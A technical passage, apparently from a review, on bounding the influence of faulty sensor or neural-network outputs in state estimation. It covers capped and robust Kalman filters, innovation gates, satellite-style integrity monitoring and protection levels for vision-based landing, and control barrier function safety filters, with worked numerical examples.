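Without the outliers, the two-pass filter had larger errors than the Kalman filter, at 1.50 against 1.40 for the vehicle and 0.78 against 0.68 for the reactors. This is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for protection against isolated outliers. But the vehicle's position is a state with a = 1, so a faulty sensor that pushed the estimate in the same direction at every step could move it without limit. The test did not include such a fault.

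A designer can go further and let the correction shrink again when the innovation is very large. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, do this by treating an implausible reading as a noisy one. For an innovation ν, their filter computes the weight

w² = 1 / (1 + ν²/c²)

and then runs the usual Kalman update with the sensor variance R replaced by R/w². The constant c sets the scale at which a reading starts to lose weight. With c at 1.8 m in the filter above, the reading of 51 m moves the estimate by only 1.6 cm, and no reading can move it by more than about 20 cm. The standard deviation stays at 0.30 m, which correctly reflects that the filter has learned almost nothing from the reading.

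Duran-Martin and colleagues also prove that a false reading has a bounded influence on their filter if the weight w is bounded and falls fast enough to keep w² times the size of the reading bounded too. They measure influence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filter's probability distribution after the false reading and the one it would have had after the original reading, which accounts for both the estimate and the covariance. This divergence has no upper limit for the Kalman filter.

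The theorem covers one reading and assumes that all earlier readings were the same in both cases. A long fault can loosen the limit, because the filter's variance grows while it discounts its readings, and the gain grows with the variance. If the process noise Q is 0.018, as in the previous section, a single well-chosen reading after 50 wildly wrong ones could move the estimate by about 1.3 m instead of 20 cm. The same growth helps the filter recover when the prediction was wrong and the readings were right.

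In their main test, Duran-Martin and colleagues tracked a simulated object moving across a plane at nearly constant velocity. They ran 500 trials of 1,000 steps with heavy-tailed noise, then repeated them with a fault that doubled the reported position in 5% of readings. Their filters tracked the object well where the Kalman filter did not, and ran just as fast. Two earlier robust filters took 1.2 to 5.3 times as long. One variant of the method acts as a gate because it gives zero weight to readings beyond a threshold. Its errors had a heavy tail in the trials with the fault.

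In Yang and Boyd's tests, the weighted filter had errors of 3.50 for the vehicle and 1.79 for the reactors, slightly worse than a one-pass saturated filter. Those tests included shocks to the machine, which Duran-Martin and colleagues acknowledge their method does not handle. The method also needs known values of Q and R.

### Caps that adapt

A fixed cap is hard to choose without knowing how large the faults will be. Two groups have proposed caps that adjust to recent innovations, but their rules work in opposite directions.

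Fang, Haile and Wang (2019), in *Robust Extended Kalman Filtering for Systems with Measurement Outliers*, close the cap when innovations are large. Their filter keeps a running measure ε of the squared innovations and uses it to update the square of the cap, σ:

next ε = λ₂ε + γ₂ν²

next σ = λ₁σ + γ₁εe^(−ε)

The term εe^(−ε) rises until ε reaches 1 and then falls toward zero, so moderate innovations keep the cap high and large ones let it fall. In their test, λ₁ was 0.5, λ₂ was 0.1, γ₁ was 100 and γ₂ was 9 for the position readings. With those values, an innovation that stays at 0.3 leads to a cap of 8.6, so the filter uses the innovation in full. An innovation that stays at 1 leads to a cap of 0.3, and one that stays at 2 leads to a cap of less than a millionth.

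Fang and colleagues tested the saturated filter on a simulated wheeled robot that took satellite position and compass readings ten times a second. They added four five-second faults, ranging from small random errors to a constant position offset of 100. An ordinary extended Kalman filter failed completely. Adding a gate at three standard deviations prevented serious divergence, but the estimates were still unreliable. The saturated filter stayed close to the true path. When its cap let through almost no correction from the sensors, it had to rely on the robot's speed and steering signals, which the simulated faults did not affect.

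A large, lasting innovation may also mean that the estimate is wrong, in which case the shrinking cap limits how much accurate readings can correct it. Fang and colleagues report that the filter handled poor initial estimates well in further simulations. One likely reason is that the cap can shrink by at most 29% per cycle, which leaves time for several large corrections before it becomes small. False readings can also move the estimate by large amounts during that time.

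The filter's error bound applies to linear systems without noise, under further conditions on the design. The bound also grows with the size of the largest outlier, so it does not establish bounded influence. In simulation, the filter did much better than the theorem guarantees.

Alessandri and Zaccarian's "stubborn" observer does the reverse and opens the cap when innovations persist. For one sensor, its rule is

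next σ = λσ + rν²

where the cap is again the square root of σ. In one of their designs λ is 0.44 and r is 0.31. If ordinary innovations are about 1, the cap is about 0.75. Suppose a false reading then produces an innovation of 100. The observer uses only 0.75 of it, because the cap still depends on earlier innovations. In the next cycle, though, the cap is 56, and it then falls by about a third per cycle. A second false reading straight after the first would do serious damage. Fang and colleagues accordingly describe the stubborn observer as suited only to occasional, isolated outliers.

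Alessandri and Zaccarian tested two versions on a simulated point moving in a plane, with a position reading every second and outliers at regular intervals. They added the adaptive cap to an existing Luenberger observer in one version, and designed the gain and the cap together in the other. The table gives the median position error over 1,000 runs of 100 seconds.

| Outliers | Luenberger observer | Same observer with adaptive cap | Gain and cap designed together |
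|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Every 30 s, 100 times ordinary noise | 15.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Every 20 s, 1,000 times ordinary noise | 186.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Every 10 s, 10,000 times ordinary noise | 2,776.9 | 272.5 | 106.8 |

The stubborn observer is weak against repeated outliers, but in return it can recover from any initial error. Alessandri and Zaccarian prove that without noise this error goes to zero, even for machines with a above 1. The argument about the skid then implies that a constant sensor offset must affect the estimate.

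Astolfi, Alessandri and Zaccarian (2021), in *Stubborn and Dead-Zone Redesign for Nonlinear Observers and Filters*, confirm that for linear systems with one sensor, a constant sensor error causes exactly the same estimation error with the adaptive cap as without it, once the estimate has settled. In their simulation of an oscillator, a brief false sensor pulse caused a peak error of 1.343 in the ordinary observer and 0.068 in the stubborn observer, which has the cap. Under a constant sensor error of 1, both observers settled at the same error.

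They also tried a dead zone, which ignores small innovations and subtracts a threshold from larger ones. The threshold is proportional to the recent size of the innovations, so the observer in effect gives the sensor less weight and its own model more. The dead zone cut the lasting error in the oscillator from 0.707 to 0.471. The proof requires that the machine have no component with a = 1, so it doesn't apply to an aircraft's distance from the centreline. By the earlier argument, no such result could apply to that distance.

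### Several sensors

Redundant sensors can provide the missing information, which makes a cap much more useful. Suppose the gain of 0.5 in the example with a = 1 is divided equally among five sensors, each with its own innovation capped at 1. If two sensors fail and push the estimate upward at the cap, together they add 0.2 per cycle. The three accurate sensors each pull the estimate back by 0.1 times the error. The error settles at 0.67, however long the fault lasts and whatever the false readings are, whereas with a single sensor it had no limit.

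If three of the five sensors fail together, the accurate ones can no longer keep the estimate from drifting away. Even if only two fail, the other three can bring the estimate back only from errors below 2.1 when a = 1.05.

He, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks*, develop this idea for networks of sensors that each run a filter and exchange estimates with their neighbours. Each filter caps the size of its innovation ν at β by multiplying it by the smaller of 1 and β/|ν|. They prove that the error stays bounded under arbitrary false data, even if the set of compromised sensors changes over time, provided the design meets a condition that limits how many sensors can be compromised at once. *Secure distributed filtering for unstable dynamics under compromised observations* (2019) applies a similar scheme to unstable systems.

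He and colleagues acknowledge that a large β lets through nearly all accurate readings but also lets an attacker move the estimate a long way, while a very small β means that accurate readings contribute little.

### When the input is a network's output

Most of the tests above scattered outliers independently or spaced them well apart, but a network's errors often come in long runs. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, treats position errors caused by rain as independent from one frame to the next. By contrast, it treats an error caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car as recurring in every frame while the car is in view. The aircraft's own shadow has a similar effect on TaxiNet. Conventional sensors can have the same problem. Falcon and colleagues note that errors in satellite positioning are often correlated over time.

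Suppose a Kalman filter with a gain of 0.2 receives TaxiNet's position output, and the network errs by 2 m in the same direction in every image. Without a cap, the estimate is off by 1.79 m after ten images. With a cap of 0.3 m on each correction, it is off by 1.77 m. The cap reduces only the first two corrections, because the later ones are already smaller than 0.3 m.

A much tighter cap would help, but it would slow recovery. At one image a second, the designer would have to limit each correction to 5 cm to keep a persistent error from moving the estimate by more than 1.5 m in a 30-second run. If the aircraft then skidded 3 m sideways, the filter would need 55 seconds to bring its error down to 25 cm, even if the network were right the whole time. It makes more sense to specify the limit per second than per image, because at ten images a second the same cap per image would allow ten times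 the drift.

Setting the cap from recorded data is also harder for a network's output. Yang and Boyd search for the caps that best predict the next reading, which doesn't require knowing the true state. But if the recording contains long runs of the same network error, a filter that follows the error will predict the next output better than one that limits it, so the search will favour a loose cap. A designer would need recordings that include an independent measurement of the true position and cover the conditions in which the network fails.

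Where the cap is applied also matters. In the Kalman filter, a limit on the innovation also limits the correction, because the designer can compute the gain's largest value from its formula. KalmanNet's gain is learned and may itself change in response to a bad reading, so capping the innovation doesn't guarantee a limit on the correction unless the gain is also limited. The designer should instead cap the correction after the innovation has been multiplied by the gain, because that limit holds whatever the network outputs. The version of TaxiNet that maps an image directly to a rudder command has no estimate to correct, so any limit has to apply to the command itself.

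A cap on the size of each correction is most useful against brief, large network errors, such as those caused by glare in a single frame. During longer faults, it mainly limits how fast the estimate can go wrong. With a cap of 0.3 m per correction and one image a second, the network's outputs cannot move the estimate by 1.5 m in less than five seconds. That gives another monitor, which checks the estimate against independent evidence, time to find the fault.

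## Testing an estimate against redundant evidence

The easiest evidence to obtain for checking a new reading is the filter's own prediction, which the filter already computes in every cycle. A gate compares the reading with this prediction. Stronger tests compare several simultaneous measurements with one another, which requires more measurements than the state has unknowns.

### The innovation gate

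A gate judges each innovation ν against the variance S that the filter expects it to have. Errors in the prediction and in the sensor both contribute to the innovation, so in the scalar filter S = P⁻ + R. The gate then computes

d = ν² / S

and discards the reading if d exceeds a threshold. If the filter's model is correct and the noise is Gaussian, d follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. An engineer decides what share of correct readings the gate may discard and looks up the matching threshold. For a false rejection rate of 5% it is 3.84, and for 1% it is 6.63. The common setting of three standard deviations corresponds to a threshold of 9 and a rate of 0.27%.

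In the filter from the first section, P⁻ is 0.09 and R is 0.36, so S is 0.45. A reading 1.5 m from the prediction gives d = 2.25/0.45 = 5. The gate discards this reading at the 5% setting and accepts it at the 1% setting.

A lower threshold catches more faults but discards more correct readings. The table shows how often this gate would miss a single faulty reading, for three sizes of sensor error.

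| Threshold | Correct readings discarded | 1 m errors missed | 2 m errors missed | 3 m errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 | 5% | 68% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 6.63 | 1% | 86% | 34% | 3% |
| 9 | 0.27% | 93% | 51% | 7% |

None of these settings catches most 1 m errors, because ordinary noise often produces innovations of that size. But the harm from a single missed error is limited. At a threshold of 9, the largest innovation that can pass is 2.0 m, which moves the estimate by 40 cm with a gain of 0.2. A cap also limits the influence of one reading, but the gate reduces that influence to zero beyond the threshold.

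A slow fault can pass the gate indefinitely. Suppose the sensor's error grows by 10 cm every cycle. The filter follows it, so the average innovation settles at 50 cm, which corresponds to a d of only 0.56. After 30 cycles the estimate is off by 2.6 m, and the gate has discarded hardly more readings than usual.

When a measurement has several components, S becomes a matrix and the statistic becomes d = νᵀS⁻¹ν, which accounts for correlations between the components. The statistic has one degree of freedom per component, so the threshold for a 1% false rejection rate rises to 9.21 for two components and 16.8 for six.

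Some designs separate discarding a reading from declaring the sensor faulty. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a detector that labels a data stream suspect after a set number of consecutive readings above the threshold, and faulty after a larger number. The detector also suspends new fault declarations while the filter's covariance is large, because the innovations then carry little information. If each reading has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold and ten readings arrive per second, a single reading exceeds it by chance about every ten seconds. Three in a row would do so about once a day if the readings were independent. Waiting for consecutive readings delays fault detection, and a skid would also trigger the rule.

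### What a false rejection costs

The gate discards the readings that disagree most with the prediction, and the prediction may be wrong. Discarding one correct reading in a hundred can therefore do harm, although discarding the same share at random would not.

*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) reports this loss of accuracy in a simulation without faults. A filter with the correct model and noise covariances tracked a target moving at nearly constant velocity in 1,200 runs of 120 steps. The root-mean-square position error was 3.28 without a gate and 5.44 with a gate that was set to discard 5% of readings and discarded 6.4%. With the gate, the error also varied about 60 times as much from run to run, which suggests that most of the increase came from a few runs in which the filter lost the target.

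This can happen in the scalar filter. After the 3 m skid in the first section, d is 20 and the gate discards the accurate reading. With no update to shrink it, the variance P⁻ grows by the process noise Q in each cycle, and S grows with it. If Q is 0.018, as in the second section, the gate discards 31 accurate readings before S is large enough for it to accept one. At one reading a second, the controller steers by the wrong position for half a minute. If Q were zero, S would not grow, and the gate would never accept the accurate readings.

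Tuning can make the problem worse. Many filters adjust their assumed sensor noise R by checking whether recent innovations are as large as S implies. If a filter uses only accepted readings for this check, it leaves out the largest innovations, and the rest look too small. For a two-component measurement and a 5% setting, d should average 2, but among accepted readings it averages 1.69. The tuning rule then lowers R, which lowers S and tightens the gate further. In the same simulation, this rule settled on an R about 20% too low, and the share of discarded readings rose to 9.0%. To correct this, Or proposes dividing d by a known factor, 0.842 in this case, before using it for tuning. That brought the share back to 6.1%.

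In NASA's handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) repeat a recommendation that spacecraft operators be able to override an automatic rejection test by command. They also stress that the filter needs an accurate covariance to discard the right measurements. An override helps only if someone has time to use it, and no one did when a lunar lander's software rejected correct altimeter readings during the descent.

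### Gating a learned filter

KalmanNet does not compute the S that a gate needs. A network could output S separately, but an S chosen independently of the other covariances can be inconsistent with them.

Let C be the covariance between the state and the reading. In the ordinary scalar filter, C equals P⁻, the gain is C/S, and the update reduces the variance from P⁻ to P⁻ − C²/S. If a network raises C from 0.09 to 0.3 and leaves S at 0.45, the updated variance would be 0.09 − 0.2 = −0.11, which is impossible. The filter's uncertainty estimates are then inconsistent, so a gate based on its S has no clear meaning.

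Kim and colleagues prevent this in Schur-Neural KF by letting the network change only C and a second quantity L, and then calculating

S = C²/P⁻ + L²

The first term is the part of the reading's variance that comes from uncertainty about the state, and the second is the rest. In the ordinary filter, L² equals R. Because L² cannot be negative, S is always large enough for the chosen C. With C at 0.3 and L² at 0.36, S becomes 1.36 and the updated variance is 0.024. The full method applies the matrix version of this formula, known as a Schur complement, to an extended Kalman filter.

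They also prove that the correction, measured in standard deviations of the prediction, can never exceed the square root of d. Combined with a gate, this bounds the influence of a reading in a way that does not depend on the network. If the gate discards every reading with d above 9, no accepted reading can move the estimate by more than three prediction standard deviations, or 90 cm in the scalar example. The ordinary filter's limit was 40 cm, so the network's freedom more than doubles the limit. If a badly trained network outputs an S that is far too large, the gate will accept almost every reading, but the 90 cm limit will still hold. Like the gate's own limit, it covers one reading at a time.

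To test fault rejection, Kim and colleagues simulated a small vehicle that measures its distance and bearing to three beacons. Each run had 50 steps. After the first five, each step had a 10% chance of a fault that added the same error, between about 15 and 19 degrees, to all three bearings. Every filter used a gate with a nominal false rejection rate of 1%. The table gives the results over 1,500 runs.

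| Filter | Faulty readings discarded | Correct readings discarded | Share of discarded readings that were faulty | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schur-Neural KF | 93.7% | 2.5% | 80.8% | 0.210 |
| Same network without the link between C and S | 69.2% | 6.8% | 53.4% | 0.252 |
| Network that corrects the gain directly | 81.4% | 8.3% | 52.3% | 0.280 |
| Extended Kalman filter with tuned covariance | 83.9% | 3.8% | 71.3% | 0.223 |

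The two learned filters without a consistent S did worse than the conventional filter on every measure. Adding a network to a filter can therefore weaken a gate that worked before, even if the network improves accuracy on healthy data. All four filters discarded more than the nominal 1% of correct readings, probably in part because a missed fault distorts the estimate and makes the next correct readings look wrong.

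The test conditions favoured gating. The faults were large and independent of one another, and the filters' model was wrong only in omitting a correlation between motion noise and sensor noise. The training data contained the same correlation. On healthy runs from the same simulation, Schur-Neural KF's covariance was almost exactly right, with its 95% region containing 95.4% of innovations in the two directions that the correlation affected.

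*NDKF* (Farzan and Parisi, 2025) replaces the equations of motion and measurement with networks and computes S by the standard formula from the networks' derivatives. This S is also valid, but it does not account for errors in the learned equations unless a designer enlarges the covariance to cover them, which loosens any gate. Farzan and Parisi suggest combining the method with a gate but leave measurements contaminated by outliers to future work.

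### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

All these gates compare a reading with a prediction based on earlier readings, which allows a slowly growing error to go undetected. Redundant measurements allow a test that does not depend on earlier readings. Satellite navigation has used such a test, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), for decades.

A satellite receiver has to find four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its clock. Each satellite in view supplies one distance measurement. With four satellites, some position fits all the distances exactly, even if one is wrong. With five, a wrong distance generally leaves no position that fits them all, so the receiver can detect the fault. With six, it can also work out which satellite is at fault and continue without it.

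The residual is the disagreement that remains after the receiver finds the best-fitting position. Suppose three independent sensors measure an aircraft's distance from the centreline, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 m, and read 1.0, 1.0 and 4.0 m. The best fit is their average, 2.0 m, which leaves residuals of −1, −1 and 2 m. Dividing each by 0.6, squaring and adding gives 16.7. Without a fault, this sum would follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is the number of readings (three) minus the number of unknowns estimated from them (one).

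At a false alarm rate of 1% the threshold is 9.21, so the monitor rejects the average. But a monitor that rejects one good position in a hundred is of little use on an aircraft, where the standard rate for RAIM is one false alarm in 15,000. If the designer allows only one in 100,000, the threshold rises to 23.0. The same three readings then pass, even though the average is wrong by 1 m if the third sensor is at fault.

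### Checking a network that finds runway corners

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) apply the same test to a network that processes images of a runway during the approach. The network locates the runway's four corners in the image and gives each coordinate a standard deviation. Because the corners' positions on the ground are known, conventional software can then calculate the aircraft's position.

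The software first finds the aircraft pose (position and orientation) that best fits the corner positions in the image, giving more weight to corners with smaller reported standard deviations. It then calculates where a camera at that pose would see the four corners. The differences between these calculated points and the network's points are the residuals. Once the residuals are scaled by the reported standard deviations and adjusted for the fit, the sum of their squares should follow a chi-squared distribution. The monitor rejects the whole set of corners when this sum exceeds a threshold.

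Four corners supply eight coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain, as in the example with three sensors. The test adds the known shape of the runway, which does not come from the network. Valentin and colleagues wanted a check beyond the network's reported uncertainty, which can be low even when the network is wrong on images unlike those it was trained on.

The model was trained on 10,093 runway images from a public dataset and validated on another 1,261, with each image cropped around the runway. The version used for the monitoring test had a mean error of 0.80 pixels. On ordinary validation images, the test statistic closely followed its theoretical distribution.

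For the fault test, Valentin and colleagues imitated a mistake the network had made on one image, where it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. They displaced the far end by the same amount in all the validation predictions and recomputed the statistic. No pose fits both the near corners and a misplaced far end, and the statistic clearly separated the faulty cases from the ordinary ones. They show this in a histogram but do not give a detection rate or test smaller displacements, which would be harder to detect.

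This monitor's rule is not learned, but its scale comes from the standard deviations the network reports. If these are too large, they can hide real faults, and if they are too small, they cause false alarms. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest enlarging its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the real errors were 20% larger than reported, a test designed to produce one false alarm in 100,000 would produce about one in 3,000.

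### How a protection level is derived

An estimate can pass the test and still be inaccurate, as the three sensors showed. RAIM therefore computes a protection level, a bound on the error that holds with a stated probability even if an assumed kind of fault goes undetected. The monitor compares this bound with an alert limit, the largest error acceptable for the current manoeuvre. If the protection level is higher, the monitor declares the estimate unavailable, and the aircraft has to use another source.

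*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) derives such bounds for the corner-finding system. The example of the three position sensors is enough to explain the argument. Suppose the designer accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, and the same chance that the error exceeds the protection level without an alarm. Suppose each sensor also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty at any given moment.

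The designer first divides the accepted risk equally between large errors caused by noise alone and undetected faults, allowing 5 in a million for each. The probability that one of the three sensors is faulty is 3 in 10,000, so the test may miss a fault with a probability of at most (5 in a million)/(3 in 10,000), or 1.7%.

Next comes the effect of a fault. If one sensor is wrong by b metres, the average shifts by b/3. The fit absorbs this part of the fault, and no test on the residuals can reveal it. The rest appears as residuals of −b/3, −b/3 and 2b/3, which have a combined size of 1.36b after scaling by 0.6 m. The ratio of the two is the slope:

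slope = (b/3) / 1.36b = 0.245 m

The fault therefore moves the estimate by 24.5 cm for every unit of visible residual. The size of b cancels out, so this slope depends only on the arrangement and accuracy of the sensors. A steep slope is dangerous because a fault can cause a large error in the estimate while producing only a small residual.

A 5.0 m error in one sensor has a 1.7% chance of going undetected. The monitor raises an alarm when the squared residual exceeds 23.0, that is, when the residual exceeds 4.8. Without noise, a 5.0 m error would produce a residual of 6.8, but noise can hide part of it. The chi-squared distribution for faulty measurements gives the probability that the residual stays below the threshold. Smaller errors are more likely to go undetected, but they move the estimate less.

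The worst fault that the risk budget has to allow for therefore shifts the estimate by 0.245 × 6.8 = 1.7 m. Noise can add to this. The average of three sensors has a standard deviation of 0.35 m, and with a probability of all but 5 in a million its error stays within 4.6 standard deviations, or 1.6 m. The protection level is the sum:

protection level = slope × largest residual likely to be missed + noise margin = 1.7 + 1.6 = 3.3 m

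This is more than nine times the standard deviation of the estimate. The estimate's error is usually far smaller than the protection level, but a monitor can't identify the exceptions from the readings alone.

The calculation for the runway differs in three respects. A faulty corner can be displaced in any direction in the image, so Bruvik and colleagues use the steepest slope across all directions and all four corners. They repeat this for every component of the pose, since a fault that barely affects the height may badly affect the distance to the runway. The relation between pose and pixels is nonlinear, so they replace it with a linear approximation around the fitted pose, and the bound is valid only as far as that approximation is accurate.

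### Protection levels for a simulated runway

Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, seen by a 12-megapixel camera on the usual 3-degree approach. They assumed a standard deviation of one pixel for each corner coordinate, with the same risks and fault rate as in the example above.

At 2 km from the runway, the protection level for distance along the track was more than 700 m, and the bounds for sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 m. A sideways bound in that range is too loose to confirm that the aircraft is lined up with a runway only 50 m wide. The bound for pitch was below half a degree, but those for roll and yaw were above 4 degrees.

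This is largely because a runway seen nearly head-on moves in the image in almost the same way when the aircraft flies forward as when it changes pitch, so the two are hard to separate in the fit. If another instrument supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain and the ambiguity disappears. The bounds at 2 km then fall to under 140 m along the track, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m in height. These bounds assume the supplied orientation is exact, so they do not cover a fault in the other instrument.

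Using more points on the runway also tightens the bounds. At 1 km, the along-track bound fell from over 400 m with four points to about 32 m with 20 and under 26 m with 30. The noise margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, and the part due to faults shrinks somewhat faster. Both are proportional to the pixel noise, so a network twice as accurate would halve every bound, provided its reported uncertainties were correct.

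These are calculated bounds for simulated geometry, and Bruvik and colleagues have not yet checked them against real images. The bounds suggest that four corners are too few for a landing system that has to estimate its full pose from the camera. A system with 20 or more points, or with an independent source of orientation, is more promising.

### Faults that leave no residual

The protection level is finite only because Bruvik and colleagues assume that only certain faults can occur. If all three position sensors are wrong by the same 50 m, the average is wrong by 50 m and the residuals are zero. Any fault that looks exactly like a change in the state also makes the estimate wrong while leaving the residuals at zero. Without the restriction on faults, the slope has no upper limit and the protection level is infinite.

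With four corners, only one can be faulty, because fitting a pose takes six coordinates and each healthy corner supplies two. Allowing for two faulty corners requires at least five points. Yet some plausible mistakes affect two corners at once. Bruvik and colleagues mention a misidentified runway edge as a possible fault, and an edge joins two corners. Valentin and colleagues displaced the far end of the runway, which also has two corners, by 184 m. Their residual test detected that fault because it did not resemble a change of pose, but the four-corner protection level does not cover it.

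The calculation neglects double faults on the assumption that they are rare. If each corner fails independently in one image in 10,000, two or more corners fail together in about 6 images in 100 million, a negligible part of the accepted risk of one in 100,000. This result depends heavily on the assumed fault rate and on independence. At a fault rate of 1.3 in 1,000 per corner, double faults alone would use up the entire risk budget, and the method could not give a bound. The same would happen at the original rate if one corner fault in 40 were accompanied by a second.

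Satellite operators can estimate fault rates from historical records. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable records exist for networks that locate points in images, and they leave measuring the fault rate to future work. To show with 95% confidence that double faults affect fewer than one image in 100,000, an engineer would need about 300,000 independent images with no double faults, and those images would have to represent the conditions in which the system will fly.

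Correlated errors weaken the test even when no corner has failed outright. Valentin and colleagues note that detection gets worse as the corners' pixel errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors are impossible to detect. In Bruvik and colleagues' camera, shifting all four corners by 13 pixels in the same direction has nearly the same effect as turning the aircraft by a tenth of a degree. The fitted pose would include that turn and leave almost no residual. Errors from one network are likely to be correlated to some degree, because the same glare, rain or blur affects every corner it locates. Three sensors built on different principles would provide better evidence than three outputs of one network, although a common cause or an attacker could still corrupt all three measurements.

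In the extreme case, the position estimate can be wrong without any pixel error. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, and the network accurately finds the four corners of the wrong one. The corners fit a pose perfectly, the reported uncertainties are correct, and the protection level is as small as it ever gets, but the estimated position is off by the distance between the runways.

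An innovation gate would detect the network switching from one runway to the other halfway through the approach, because the estimated position would jump by hundreds of metres in one cycle. If the network had misidentified the runway in its first image and the filter had started from that position, only another source, such as a satellite receiver, could reveal the error.

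## Limiting the control action when the estimate may be wrong

An aircraft position estimated from the wrong one of two parallel runways can pass a residual test perfectly, and the controller will then act on it. A monitor placed after the controller can still reduce the harm by restricting what the controller does with any estimate, whether or not it is correct.

### Caps on size, rate and duration

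The simplest such monitor caps the control command, whatever the estimator outputs. A size cap limits the steering angle, braking force or torque; a rate cap limits how fast the command can change; and a duration cap limits how long it can last.

A size cap alone is enough if the machine would stay safe even with the largest permitted command applied forever. For example, suppose the machine's state follows next x = ax + u, with a = 0.9 and u capped at 0.2 in either direction. Without disturbances, a machine that starts near zero can never get further than 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 from zero, so the cap is enough if the safe range extends to 3.

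With a = 1, the same command moves the state by 0.2 every cycle, so the state drifts without limit. A taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline behaves like this, which is why an aircraft limited to 12 degrees of steering can still leave the runway in four and a half seconds. A rate cap of 6 degrees per second would delay that by only about one second. A duration cap that straightens the wheel after two seconds would leave the aircraft 2.1 m off the line but pointing 24 degrees away from it. The aircraft would then run off the edge about four seconds later.

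Caps can also do harm. With a = 1.05 and the same cap of 0.2, the controller cannot bring the machine back once x exceeds 4, even with a perfect estimate. A designer has to leave the controller enough authority for real emergencies. Caps work well where little authority is needed. For instance, Boeing's redesign of the 737 MAX limits how often and how far the automatic nose-down function can act.

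### Safety filters and the braking car

A safety filter changes the proposed action only as far as safety requires, so its limit depends on the state.

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. The safe set consists of all combinations of distance d and speed v that leave enough room, and the margin

h = d − v²/10

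is positive inside that set and zero at its edge. A function like h is a control barrier function if, everywhere in the safe set, some available action satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α determines how fast the margin h may shrink. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 m may shrink at no more than 10 m/s. The permitted rate falls to zero along with the margin, so h cannot become negative.

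When the car accelerates at u, its margin h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/5). At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, h is 20 m and the condition requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². If the main controller proposes holding speed, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s², but if it proposes braking at 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At the same speed, the car may hold its speed at 80 m but must brake fully at 40 m. Full braking keeps h constant, so an acceptable action always exists.

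Now suppose the distance estimate may be wrong by up to 3 m and the speed estimate by up to 1 m/s. The car may actually be travelling at 21 m/s, in which case it needs 44.1 m to stop, and it may be 3 m closer than estimated. It must therefore start braking fully when the estimated distance is 47.1 m. If the estimates are exact, it stops 7.1 m early.

Estimation errors are dangerous only when they overstate the safety margin. Errors that understate it restrict the system more than necessary but keep it safe. The filter in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore needs a bound only on how much the estimate can overstate the margin.

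The estimate also has to be recent. If it is 0.2 seconds old, the car may have travelled another 4.2 m. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a safety filter, along with feasible corrective actions and a fallback for when the calculation fails. Whether an action is feasible depends on the model of the machine. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a car with the worst permitted estimation errors would start braking at an estimated distance of 47.1 m and still hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

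### The measurement-robust condition

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced a general way to build the estimation error into the barrier condition. Let A(x) be the rate at which the margin changes without any control action, and B(x) the change that one unit of action adds. The ordinary condition is then A(x) + B(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0. Their version uses the estimate x̂ and subtracts an allowance for error:

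A(x̂) + B(x̂)u + αh(x̂) − ε(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃|u|) ≥ 0

Here ε is the largest possible estimation error, and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the most that A, αh and B can change per unit of error. The term εℓ₁ allows for the margin shrinking faster than it appears to, and εℓ₂ allows for the margin being smaller than it appears. The last term grows with the size of the action because the action's effect is also uncertain, so a stronger action is not always safer.

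The allowance is easy to compute but conservative. For the car, with separate error bounds for distance and speed and constants valid up to 25 m/s, it is 6 m/s under full braking. At α = 0.5 this equals 12 m of margin, so the car must brake fully at an estimated 52 m instead of 47.1 m. The extra 4.9 m arises because the condition adds the worst cases of all the terms, although no single state produces them all. For example, if the car is faster than estimated, its margin shrinks faster without braking, but braking also restores it faster.

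The gap widens as the error bound grows. The table gives the estimated distance at which full braking must begin.

| Error bound | Checking every possible state | Measurement-robust condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 40 m |
| 3 m and 1 m/s | 47.1 m | 52 m |
| 6 m and 2 m/s | 54.4 m | 64 m |
| 12 m and 4 m/s | 69.6 m | 88 m |

If the error bound is too large, the condition may have no solution. Dean and colleagues show that a solution exists if, at every estimate, either B is larger than its own uncertainty εℓ₃ or the machine would satisfy the condition with no control action. They use this result to calculate how accurate the estimator must be in each state, and therefore where to collect the most training images. The calculation assumes the actuators can supply an action of any size.

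In simulation, a Segway had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. With a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured pitch, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter, with its error bound ε set to 0.2, kept it inside. In a second test, a regression model trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and pitch from a camera. The Segway again left the safe set under the ordinary filter, with a largest estimation error of 0.183. It stayed inside under the robust filter, even though the largest error in that run, 0.201, was slightly above the assumed bound.

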